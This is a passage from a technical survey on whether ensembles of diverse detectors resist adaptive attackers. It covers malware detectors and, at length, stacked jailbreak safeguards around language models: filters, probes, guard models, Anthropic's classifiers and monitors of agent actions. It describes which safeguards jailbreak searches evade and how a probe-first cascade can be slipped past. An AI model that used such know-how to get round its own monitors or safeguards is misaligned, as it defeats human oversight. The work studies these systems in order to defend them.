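PEberus clearly did better than the other two defences, but its diversity is only one possible reason. Quiring and colleagues do not report how many attacks each member stopped or how PEberus performs with members removed, so one or two members may account for most of the result. They also improved individual models. All four Ember models, for example, ignore file-header features such as the timestamp, because attackers can easily change them. A single model with the same improvements might have achieved part of the gain.

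The attackers' limited knowledge may also explain part of the 71-point gap between PEberus and the baseline. Ember's features are public, so attackers could build close copies of the baseline and practise on them in private. They had no such copy of PEberus's structural checks or of its monotonic model, which Quiring and colleagues trained on 22,000 files of their own. PEberus's code is now public, so it no longer has the protection of secrecy. Most attackers also relied on general expertise in disguising malware rather than a systematic search against a learned model, so the contest provides little evidence about attackers who would do such a search.

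A fairer test of diversity would set PEberus and its best single member to the same false-alarm rate, then compare how well each detects malware from attackers who know both equally well.

### Single networks and ensembles under mixed attacks

Li and Li (2020), in *Adversarial Deep Ensemble*, came closer to such a test with Android malware. They used apps from two collections, Drebin and Androzoo, and described each app by 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. Their six detectors were an unprotected neural network, three adversarially trained single networks, and two adversarially trained ensembles. The strongest single network and both ensembles learned from the same mixture of four attacks. Members of the diversified ensemble also learned individually from different attacks.

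Li and Li ran 26 attacks on 800 malicious apps from each collection. One of the most damaging was a mixed attack, which tries several methods, keeps the result that misleads the detector most and repeats the process from there. An attacker with white-box access used it directly on each detector. In a separate test, Li and Li made the same attack against the other five detectors and checked whether the altered apps transferred. The table gives the share of malicious apps that each detector still caught:

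| Data and attack | Unprotected network | Hardened single network | Ensemble | Diversified ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, no attack | 96.6% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Drebin, mixed attack, white-box | 0% | 63.1% | 36.1% | 51.0% |
| Drebin, mixed attack, transferred | 23.1% | 94.2% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| Androzoo, no attack | 97.8% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 98.1% |
| Androzoo, mixed attack, white-box | 0.6% | 19.1% | 36.5% | 30.1% |
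| Androzoo, mixed attack, transferred | 3.5% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 97.2% |

Both ensembles caught more of the transferred attacks than the hardened single network did. The single network did better than the ensembles against the white-box attacker on Drebin, but worse on Androzoo.

The Androzoo comparison is biased towards the ensembles because they flagged 4.3% and 3.7% of harmless apps, while the single network flagged only 2.1%. Lowering the single network's threshold until it flagged as many harmless apps would have caught more attacks too, but Li and Li did not measure how many more. The Drebin result is more reliable because the single network won there without flagging more harmless apps than either ensemble.

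Li and Li also measured the correlation between members' scores on attacked Drebin apps. Under the mixed attack, the average correlation between two members was 0.18 in the ordinary ensemble and 0.39 in the diversified one. The diversified ensemble's members were more alike, although they were meant to be more diverse, yet it caught 51% of the attacks and the ordinary ensemble caught 36%. Apparently, how hard each member is to fool can matter more than how different the members are.

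A theorem in the same paper shows that if the errors of five members do not tend to cancel out, the squared error of their average score is at least a fifth of the best member's. Even in the ideal case, the average is still badly wrong if an attacker can cause large errors in all five members. The theorem does not guarantee that the ensemble will beat its best member.

Li and Li's ensembles average their members' scores, so one member's badly wrong score can cancel out another's alarm. PEberus avoids this by flagging a file if any member flags it. The Drebin result therefore does not show that PEberus would have done worse than its best member.

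### Twelve detectors compared

The *CARE* evaluation covers more kinds of ensemble. Zhang and colleagues combined neural networks with each other, decision-tree models with each other, and networks with tree models. On a set of network traffic data, three attacks that work by querying the detector had these success rates:

| Detector | ZOO | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 3% | 4% | 40% |
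| Four single neural networks | 2–3% | 62–66% | 68–78% |
| Ensemble of networks | 39% | 58% | 66% |
| Single decision tree | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ensemble of tree models | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Ensemble of networks and tree models | 50% | 97% | 97% |

Combining networks helped slightly against two of the attacks but made the third, ZOO, far more successful. The most varied ensemble, which combined networks and tree models, was easier to fool than any single network under all three attacks. Logistic regression, the simplest model in the table, did better than every ensemble. Zhang and colleagues also let the attacker adjust the mix of methods to the target, and on every data set where they tried this, more than half of the attacks on ensembles succeeded.

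The training method made more difference than the number of models. On Windows malware data, Zhang and colleagues stopped 91% of adaptive attacks by training against a weighted mixture of attacks. Weighting all the attacks equally stopped 15%, and training against whichever attack was strongest stopped under 1%.

However, the 91% comes from a weak kind of adaptive attack. In all 12 comparisons (four data sets with three training methods each), the adaptive attack did exactly as well as the best of the six ordinary attacks in the same test. In effect, the attacker chose the best existing method instead of devising a new one for this defence.

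Most of the *CARE* attacks also changed feature values rather than actual files. Zhang and colleagues used rules to keep the altered values realistic. They tested complete Windows programs against only one neural network, and the strongest attack cut its detection rate from 84.5% to 29.5%. They acknowledge that their measure of a small change does not reflect how much harder some features are to alter than others.

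### A classifier backed by a drift detector

A malicious file that a classifier passes may still look unusual. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, paired a malware classifier with a drift detector, which looks for files unlike those in the training data. Analysts inspect the 500 files from one month that the drift detector ranks as most unusual, about 8% of the Windows files and 12% of the Android files. To succeed, an attacker must get a malicious file past the classifier and keep it out of those 500.

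The attacker in this study knows 10% of the training files but cannot inspect the real models, so the attack has to be developed on substitute models and transfer to the real ones. It must also be a single change applied to all malware, and it can raise feature values but not lower them. For Windows programs, only 17 of the 2,381 features can change without breaking the file.

These restrictions did little to protect the classifier on its own. Attacks on Windows malware succeeded 78% of the time with the smallest changes and 100% of the time with larger ones. When a drift detector called CADE was added, which measures how far a file is from typical harmless and malicious files, larger changes could make the attack less successful. A large change that made the classifier more confident that a file was harmless could also make the file unlike any that CADE had learned from, so the attacker's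 need to evade the classifier conflicted with the need to evade CADE.

Evading another drift detector, Transcendent, conflicted less with evading the classifier. Transcendent treats a file as typical if it lies far from a boundary between harmful and harmless files, so a large change to a file can evade both. On Windows malware, attacks succeeded much more often when Transcendent used measurements from an ordinary classification network than from one trained to keep the two classes far apart. Giving a second detector a different purpose therefore helps little if it judges files much as the first does.

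### A random choice among selected members

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) turns a single classifier into ten. Each uses its own selection of features and learns from slightly noisy data. The ensemble classifies each input by adding up the probabilities from a random third of the classifiers. The attacker sees only the verdicts and can submit unlimited inputs, but uses only one search method.

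The attack succeeded every time against the original classifier and 32% of the time against the ensemble. The ensemble also took more queries to evade than the original in 78% of cases. The attack's success rate against the ensemble rose to 36% without the random choice and to 51% without the feature selection. Randomness therefore contributed little to the defence, much as in the retests on images.

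These numbers are weak evidence about malware, because the test used 600 artificial data points with ten features each, and the attack did not have to keep a program working. The search method was also designed for classifiers that define at least one convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. An ensemble whose members change may not have such a region, so an attack designed for the ensemble could do better. Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues rank the features in three ways, and each member uses a smaller or larger number of the top features from one ranking. This is another weakness, because members that use the same ranking always share its highest-placed features, and changing those could affect several members at once.

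### Commercial antivirus engines side by side

VirusTotal, an online service, runs each submitted file through more than 70 commercial antivirus scanners. Li and Li used it to test whether attacks transfer to products in use. They altered 800 malicious Drebin apps to fool their own diversified ensemble, then submitted the originals and the altered versions.

At least 24 engines flagged about 99% of the original apps, but fewer than 25 flagged most of the altered ones. Kaspersky, ESET-NOD32 and F-Secure caught nearly as many altered apps as originals, while McAfee, Comodo and Symantec missed many more. Blocking any app that at least one engine flagged would have stopped all 800 altered apps, but requiring more than half of the engines to agree would have let most of them through. Disagreement among the engines could also have served as a warning, an idea Smutz and Stavrou proposed for malware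 ensembles in 2016.

Some of the altered apps probably no longer worked. Li and Li took ten of them at random and discarded two whose originals would not run in the test environment either. Of the other eight, three ran, two installed but failed to run, and three could not be installed. With so few apps, the true share that still worked could be from about 9% to 76%. The attack also did not target the engines themselves, so an attacker who practised on copies of the engines might get past more of them.

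An any-alarm rule over 70 engines would probably raise too many false alarms to be usable. To label the Androzoo collection, Li and Li submitted 134,976 apps to VirusTotal and counted an app as malicious if at least five engines flagged it, and as harmless if none did. This gave them 15,467 malicious and 91,295 harmless apps. The remaining 28,214, about 21%, presumably had between one and four alarms. If half of these were harmless, the any-alarm rule would have a false-alarm rate of about 13%.

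### Why ten engines may amount to far fewer opinions

Engines from different companies can depend on each other in several ways. A company may license another's engine, or two companies may learn from the same collection of malware. VirusTotal also shows each engine's verdict on a file, so a company could adopt its competitors' verdicts. A detector trained on Androzoo's labels learns to reproduce the engines' combined verdict, including labels that mark malware as harmless because every engine missed it.

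A simple formula gives a sense of how much dependence reduces the value of extra engines. Suppose that n engines give scores with equal variance, and that every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average is then (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of one score, compared with 1/n if they were independent. The n engines therefore steady the average only as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent engines would. The result falls quickly as the correlation rises:

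| Correlation between engines | Ten engines are worth | Seventy engines are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 70 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, adding sixty engines to the first ten helps about as much as adding half an independent engine. Li and Li did not measure correlations between the commercial engines. For the five members of their own ensembles, the correlations under the mixed attack were 0.18 and 0.39. If all the members counted equally, five members would be worth about 2.9 and 2.0 independent ones, respectively.

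The formula applies to averages and, roughly, to counts of alarms. A rule that flags a file when any engine raises an alarm depends on how often all the engines miss the same file. The joint-failure identity gives that rate for two engines, but pairwise correlations are not enough to determine it for ten.

Diversity is lowest when engines copy each other's verdicts. If six of ten engines copy a seventh and the other three work independently, there are only four independent verdicts. If each of those four misses 10% of attacks, 1 attack in 10,000 gets past all ten engines. With ten independent engines, 1 in 10 billion would.

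When engines copy each other's verdicts, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a rule blocks a file when at least five of ten engines flag it, and each engine that reaches its own verdict wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. If all ten engines are independent, the rule wrongly blocks about 1 harmless file in 40 million. If six of them copy a seventh, a single mistake by that engine produces seven alarms, so the rule wrongly blocks 1 harmless file in 100.

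An operator who tests engines on old malware can easily miss that some engines copy others' verdicts. Suppose that one engine detects a new attack on the first day and six others copy its verdict over the following week. A test run a month later would show that all seven detect the file. But six of them would have let the attack through on the first day, and they would have had no verdict to copy if the first engine had missed it. Tests of antivirus diversity should therefore use the verdicts from when a file first appeared. Repeating the scan every day would also reveal engines whose verdicts regularly change soon after another's, although the same pattern can arise when one company is slower to analyse the same files.

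## Measured diversity in safeguards around language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. Companies that offer language models often stack several safeguards against jailbreaks, which act at different points between the prompt and the answer:

- An input filter checks the prompt before the model processes it, for instance for strings of improbable text.
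- A guard model is a separate language model that classifies prompts, answers or both as harmful or harmless.
- A probe is a small classifier that reads the protected model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes text.
- A change to generation affects how the model produces its answer, for example through an added instruction to refuse harmful requests.
- An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it, or while the model is still writing it.

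Safeguards that change how a model generates text raise no alarm, so they are not detectors, but operators combine them with detectors in the hope that the combination will be harder to evade. An alarm from any one detector is usually enough to block a request.

Security guides commonly recommend stacking safeguards, sometimes on the grounds that different safeguards probably make unrelated mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no study that had tested this for any pair of safeguards, so they measured it themselves.

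### Seven safeguards, attacked one at a time

They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training, and tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark. An automated search altered the prompt for each behaviour over many rounds. The attacker was adaptive, because the search started from prompts that already worked on the unprotected model and took the safeguard into account. They ran a separate search against each safeguard three times and had another language model judge whether the answers were harmful.

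They also counted false refusals, meaning harmless prompts that go unanswered because a safeguard blocks them or the model declines. They used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

| Safeguard | What it does | Attack success | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks prompts with a stretch of text to which the protected model assigns a low probability | 72% | 8% |
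| Token-anomaly statistic | Blocks prompts with unusual surface features, without using a model | 74% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | Reads activations halfway through the protected model | 73% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | Reads activations near the start of the protected model | 75% | 15% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds an instruction that makes refusals more likely | 75% | 39% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Runs four altered copies of the prompt and returns an answer of the majority type | 65% | 20% |
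| Guard model | Classifies the prompt and the answer with a separate network of 8 billion parameters | 3% | 26% |

Only the guard model made a large difference to the attack success rate. The perturbation aggregator made a small difference, and the other five safeguards left the rate within the margin of error of the unprotected model's.

### Three ways to measure joint failure

Two safeguards can "fail together" in three senses, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each:

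- Shared vulnerable behaviours: the attacker works on each safeguard separately, with different prompts, and can elicit the same behaviour past both.
- Joint failure on one prompt: a single prompt gets past both safeguards.
- Success against the assembled stack: the attacker works on the complete system and gets a harmful answer out of it.

Suppose prompt A gets past an input filter, prompt B gets past a guard model, and both elicit the same behaviour. That behaviour counts as a shared vulnerability, even if the guard model would block A and the filter would block B, so that neither prompt gets past both safeguards. These results don't show whether an attacker could find a prompt C that does. When safeguards run in sequence, one that rewrites the prompt or adds an instruction also changes the input to the next.

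The formula for the joint failure of two detectors applies only when both are tested on the same prompt. If a researcher attacks each safeguard separately and puts the resulting correlation into the formula, the result does not describe any real system.

Multiplying the separate success rates is even worse, because each rate also depends on how often the protected model itself answers. If six safeguards never blocked anything, the attack success rate would be 74% for each one and for all six together, but multiplying the six rates would give 16%.

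### Correlation without any safeguards

Among the fifteen pairs that do not include the guard model, the correlation between vulnerable behaviours ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Correlations of about this size can arise even when no safeguards share a weakness. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeatedly attacked the unprotected model, the results of two runs correlated at 0.620 on average, and this correlation must come from the behaviours, the attack and the grading.

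Five of the 21 pairs exceeded the control's 0.620, by at most 0.026. The control varied more than that, from 0.564 to 0.658, depending on which two runs were compared. After two runs, no pair had exceeded the control, but the third run lowered the control enough to put five pairs above it. The experiment therefore gives no sign that any pairing of safeguards adds to the correlation.

Differences between the behaviours seem to be the main cause of the correlation. Vicuna produces some harmful answers readily and others hardly ever, and this affects every safeguard's results, just as difficult inputs make separately written programs fail together in Eckhardt and Lee's model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each behaviour succeeded on the unprotected model, the average correlation among the fifteen pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. Difficulty accounted for 83% of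 the correlation under a second method, which predicts the correlation that difficulty alone would cause.

The six pairs that include the guard model had correlations of only 0.01 to 0.11, but these low values mostly reflect how differently the two safeguards in each pair performed, rather than diversity. When an attack succeeds 3% of the time against one safeguard and 72% of the time against another, the correlation cannot be higher than about 0.11. The guard model and the likelihood filter reached that limit, so the attacker also got past the filter on the few behaviours where it got past the guard.

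### The same prompt sent to every safeguard

To measure how often the safeguards fail together on the same prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the 800 final prompts from one run of the searches against the seven safeguards and the unprotected model, and sent every prompt to every safeguard. The guard model blocked 786, the middle-layer probe 30 and the token-anomaly statistic 7. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none.

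The correlation between the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe was exactly 1. They work quite differently, but neither blocked anything, so both passed on whatever the unprotected model answered. A diversity score for detectors that never raise an alarm can't be used to judge whether they would complement each other at a stricter setting. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison, because a safeguard whose results match the unprotected model's has no effect.

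The detectors missed this attack but blocked other prompts. The likelihood filter blocked all 100 prompts from an older attack that produces unnatural text, but none from the main search, which produced fluent text. The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of unaltered harmful requests, but none of the altered ones. An operator who had tested these two safeguards only on the older attack and on unaltered requests would have thought both useful.

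Excluding the guard, the prompts also succeeded almost as often against the other safeguards (70%) as against the one they were made for (72%). This mainly shows that most of the safeguards did not hinder the attacker.

### The assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked six stacks as complete systems. They compared each result with the stack's best member, and with the share of behaviours that the attacker had elicited past every member in the separate tests:

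| Stack | Predicted from separate tests | Best member alone | Attacked as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 65% | 57% |
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 67% | 73% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly statistic and perturbation aggregator | 59% | 65% | 66% |

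None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. Combining the six safeguards other than the guard model did help, as 57.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with 64.7% against the best of the six alone. Based on the separate tests, the expected rate was 47.3%, so the combination achieved less than half of the expected improvement. Adding six safeguards to the guard model reduced successful attacks from 9 in 300 to 7 in 300, which could easily be chance.

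Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions among the safeguards, but chance could explain much of it. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of behaviours, and with a correlation of 0.620, both succeed on about 67%. Applying the same method to two safeguards that do nothing would therefore predict an attack success of 67%, which is seven points too low. The predictions for the four pairs were similarly too low, by seven to nine points. When a random search fails against one member by chance, the method counts that failure as protection, and with six members there are more chances for this to happen.

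Whatever the cause, operators cannot rely on separate tests to estimate how secure a stack is. All five stacks where the comparison could show a difference were less secure than predicted.

### False refusals of the stack

The seven safeguards together refused 83% of the harmless prompts. When each safeguard was tested separately, 60% of the harmless prompts went unanswered with at least one of them. The full stack refused another 23% that had been answered in every separate test. No search was involved and the result was the same in all three runs, so the safeguards must have affected each other here. The refusal-priming prompt and the perturbation aggregator both change how the model answers, and together they produced refusals that neither produced alone.

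The full stack was therefore not measurably more secure than the guard model alone, while false refusals rose from 26% to 83%. The stack refused 398 of 400 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Everyday requests look less like harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals, but the study did not measure how many.

The separate tests also gave a misleading idea of how false refusals add up. If the safeguards had refused harmless prompts independently, 81% of those prompts would have been refused by at least one safeguard. The actual figure was 60% because their false refusals overlapped. This overlap should mean fewer false refusals from stacking under the any-alarm rule, but in the assembled stack, interactions between the safeguards caused extra refusals that more than cancelled the reduction.

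### A second attack and a second model

A second attack reversed the ranking of the safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed had a language model rewrite its own prompts after reading the protected model's replies. It tried a median of 24 prompts per behaviour, compared with 720 for the first search. With so few tries, it succeeded on only 22% of behaviours even without a safeguard. But it succeeded on 19% against the guard model, compared with 3% for the first search. The margin of error for the 19% runs from 15% to 24%, which includes the 22% measured without a safeguard, so the guard model may have contributed nothing against this attack.

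The refusal-priming prompt had been useless against the first search, but it reduced the second attack's success rate to 7%. The two safeguards may therefore complement each other, since each was effective against the attack that the other failed to stop. Some prompts get past both, since 7 of 300 attacks on the full stack succeeded. But Alotaibi and Ahmed did not attack this pair by itself, so the success rate against just these two is unknown.

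They also repeated the main experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. With no safeguard, the first search succeeded on only 15% of behaviours, and the control correlation varied from 0.17 to 0.50, too widely to be useful for comparing pairs. The six safeguards other than the guard together let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with 5.3% for the best of them alone and 1.3% predicted from separate tests. None of 300 attacks got past all seven, but that stack also refused all 500 harmless prompts, so blocking every attack doesn't show that it can tell attacks from harmless prompts.

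The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts on Llama-2, but attacks succeeded almost as often with it as without it. Most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway, so a high block rate can reflect a weak attack rather than a useful detector.

These experiments have several limits. Both protected models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have now. Each setting had at most three runs, and the test with shared prompts on Vicuna had only one. Every attack was a single message. Two automated graders agreed on only 78% to 87% of a sample of answers, though this cannot explain a drop from 74% to 3%. Because four of the seven safeguards almost never acted, the study is better evidence about adding weak detectors to a strong one than about combining several strong ones.

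### Fixed rules beside language-model judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a pair of detectors whose failures were close to unrelated. The detectors protect AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line, by checking each proposed action before the agent carries it out. One detector consists of 174 fixed text patterns. The other four are language models acting as judges. Yang ran them on 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 were harmful enough that a detector should block them:

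| Pair | Separate miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into the number of independent detectors that would have the same joint miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g),

where g is the geometric mean of the members' miss rates, which for two detectors is the square root of their product. For the two judges, ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the second judge adds roughly a third of what an independent one would. For the rules and the judge, n is about 2. The lowest possible value is 1 only if the miss rates are equal, and it rises as they move apart, so n can look respectable for a pair in which one detector is simply poor.

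Across all the pairs, two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent detectors, and the rules combined with one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. An action that a detector refers to a human counts as a miss in these figures. Judges from different companies gave no clear advantage, which fits the correlated errors Kim and colleagues found in exam answers.

A detector's accuracy on its own was a poor predictor of what it added to other detectors. For each possible trio of judges, Yang counted the harmful actions that all three missed but a further detector caught. Across the four trios, the rules caught 86 of these actions and a fourth judge caught 22, although the rules and the judge had similar miss rates on their own. Adding a package of rules for cloud services cut the rules' own misses by 20%, but the total stayed at 86 because, in these tests, the judges had already caught every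 additional action that the new rules caught.

Yang did not use an adaptive attacker, and fixed rules are especially vulnerable to one because anyone who knows the patterns can write an action that matches none of them. The rules also had an advantage on much of the test data because their developers had tuned or patched them on those cases. They missed 53% of a separate set of 87 harmful actions, mostly from areas the rules were not written for. The results also do not establish independence, since for most pairs they are compatible with a moderate association as well.

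### Anthropic's classifiers

The AI company Anthropic has tested its stacks of detectors against people paid to break them. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two guard models to stop a language model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One checks the prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it. Both learned from examples that a language model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

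About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking this system, for rewards of up to $15,000. They had a description of its design and could see its replies. Nobody found the universal jailbreak they were looking for, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten test questions. The test was adaptive, but the attackers had only black-box access to the classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the testers' prompts on systems with fewer safeguards. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time with only the protected model's own safety training, 2% with the prompt classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The answer classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the prompt classifier let through. This is evidence that the two classifiers complement each other, but the comparison was not adaptive, because the testers had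 been trying to get past both classifiers and nobody searched for the best attack on the prompt classifier alone.

The system was also too strict to use, refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, built to block help with chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. It reduced the success rate of a collection of attacks from 86% to under 5%, but Sharma and colleagues did not have human testers try that version.

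A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a weakness in splitting the work between two classifiers. In some attacks, neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful when read alone, so each classifier let its half through. They replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. The example of the two malware traits that are decisive only in combination favors one model for the same reason.

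Later versions brought back a second detector. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by how often paid testers found a serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that answered more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give:

| System | Test queries | Serious vulnerabilities | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
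| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then the probe and a classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The vulnerability rate fell from about 19 per million queries for the first system to 9 for the second and third and 5 for the last. The counts are too small to rank the systems reliably. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about four vulnerabilities each in the second and last systems, so finding two and one could be partly luck. The protected models, some of the questions and the prize rules also changed between tests. Experts outside the prize programme later found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

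The best evidence that different kinds of detector complement each other comes from a separate experiment in the same paper. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks to compare a probe that read every layer of the protected model with two external classifiers of different sizes. They set each detector and each combination to flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, so no combination could do better just by raising more false alarms.

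Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier gave a much lower attack success than either alone. It also did better than averaging the two external classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run. The scores of the probe and the larger classifier were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the probe uses signals the text classifiers miss, although all were trained on the same kind of data.

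This experiment used fixed exchanges, so it had no adaptive attacker. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the weights for each average on the same data they used to score it. That probably matters little for the probe and the larger classifier, because equal weights did almost as well.

Adaptive attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system in the table, which uses this pairing. But nobody attacked the probe or the classifier alone in the same way, so we cannot tell from the single vulnerability how much the pairing contributed. The order of the two detectors also matters, because the external classifier checks only the traffic that the probe marks as suspicious, about 5.5% of the total. An attack that keeps the probe's score low enough never reaches the classifier. Running the classifier on all traffic would remove this gap but would also lose most of the savings in compute.

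The success of Anthropic's probe seems to conflict with the failure of the probes around Vicuna, which blocked none of the altered prompts. One likely reason is that Alotaibi and Ahmed checked candidate prompts against the Vicuna probe's verdict throughout the search, whereas Anthropic's testers saw only how the complete system responded. Anthropic also trained its probe on far more relevant data. An attacker who obtained a protected model's activations could search as Alotaibi and Ahmed did, which is a reason to keep the activations private.

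### Ensembles tested on existing attacks

Other papers from 2026 report gains from ensembles without this kind of test. *GuardNet* (2026) describes an ensemble that averages the scores of three small networks, one of which was trained on data that favoured catching attacks over avoiding false alarms. The ensemble's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.92, higher than any member's. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes RouteGuard, which sends each input to a guard model specialised in one type of threat. RouteGuard did better than single general-purpose guards on a collection drawn from nine data sets. Both results are benchmark scores, so they show that the members complement each other on existing examples but don't show whether the ensembles are harder to evade.

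Luo and Han (2026) ran tests closer to a real attack in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They compared 19 attacks and 15 defences, including combinations in which any guard can reject a request, and allowed attacks of the same type the same number of tries. No single defence was best everywhere, but well-chosen combinations greatly improved safety with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. The attacks were published methods not designed for a particular combination, so the gains may be smaller against an attacker who adapts to the defences.

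Their results also show how much an attack success rate depends on the number of tries. A Vicuna model gave a harmful answer to undisguised harmful requests for 58% of goals within five tries and 98% within 80. Attack success rates therefore cannot be used to compare two safeguards tested with different numbers of tries.

Benchmark scores for guard models can also be far too high. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts, some from public benchmarks and some new. The guard with the best overall accuracy, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suspects the guards learned from the public prompts during training. If so, several guards trained on the same public data could all look accurate and complementary on a benchmark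 and still miss the same new attacks.

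## Disagreement between detectors as a sign of attack

An attacker who alters an input until it passes one detector may barely change the other detectors' scores, because the search doesn't reward changing them. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) gives an example with 22 harmful prompts that an automated attack altered to fool one safety classifier. That classifier scored the altered prompts at about 0.01, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3, which the attack did not target, scored them at 0.77 on average, compared with 0.05 for harmless prompts.

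Harmless inputs usually score low on both detectors, and ordinary attacks score high on both. A low score next to a high one is therefore evidence of an attack on the detector with the low score. How strong the evidence is depends on how often harmless inputs cause the same split:

odds of an attack after a split = odds before × (share of attacks that cause a split / share of harmless inputs that cause one).

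If 75% of attacks and 5% of harmless inputs split the detectors, a split multiplies the odds of an attack by 15.

### From a split to an "uncertain" verdict

An operator can turn this into a rule in four steps:

1. Run the detectors on harmless traffic and record how far apart their scores are on each input, for example |s₁ − s₂|.
2. Choose a disagreement threshold that few harmless inputs exceed. The 95th percentile leaves 5% of them above it.
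3. In operation, give inputs below the threshold the ensemble's ordinary verdict, and mark the rest "uncertain".
4. Send the uncertain inputs to a person or to a slower analysis that uses different evidence.

Some operators compare the detectors' verdicts instead of their scores, which gives different results. If both detectors raise an alarm at 0.5, scores of 0.49 and 0.51 count as a disagreement even though they are nearly equal. Scores of 0.05 and 0.45 are far apart but count as agreement, because both are below the threshold.

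A single detector can also have a review class. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) describes a recipe from the vendor TypeSafe that sends an input to review when the estimated probability of harm reaches 0.35 and takes action at 0.70. This catches inputs near the detector's boundary, but a successful evasion can push the score far below 0.35, as it did with Leong's 22 prompts.

*Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (2017) trained the members of an ensemble to classify ordinary inputs correctly and to disagree on randomly altered ones. The finished ensemble rejected any input on which its members agreed too little.

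Step 1 is necessary because detectors also disagree when nobody is trying to fool them. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026), three language models with identical instructions judged 17,888 answers and split on 694 (3.9%). In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), Llama Guard and a judge based on a DeepSeek model split on 39 of 400 answers, which is more than half of the 75 that at least one of them called unsafe. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* attributes inconsistent judgments on borderline cases to the different safety rules that language models follow. Harmless traffic probably contains fewer borderline cases than these collections, but the operator can only learn the rate of disagreement by measuring it on their own traffic.

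### Votes inside a tree ensemble

In *When a Tree Falls*, Smutz and Stavrou (2016) looked for disagreement among the members of a single malware detector. Their main example was PDFrate, a random forest that examines 202 features of a PDF file's structure and metadata. A random forest consists of hundreds or thousands of decision trees, each of which classifies a file through a series of tests on its features. Each tree is trained on a random part of the training data using random selections of features, and the trees then vote on each file.

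If v is the share of trees that vote "malicious", the mutual agreement is

A = 2 |v − 0.5|.

The agreement A among the trees is 1 when they all vote the same way and 0 when they split evenly. If v is the fraction of trees that call a file malicious, then A = |2v − 1|. Smutz and Stavrou usually required an agreement of 50%, which makes a file uncertain when v is between 25% and 75%. For example, if 300 of 1,000 trees call a file malicious, then v = 0.3 and A = 0.4. A majority vote would classify this file as benign, but the agreement rule marks it uncertain.

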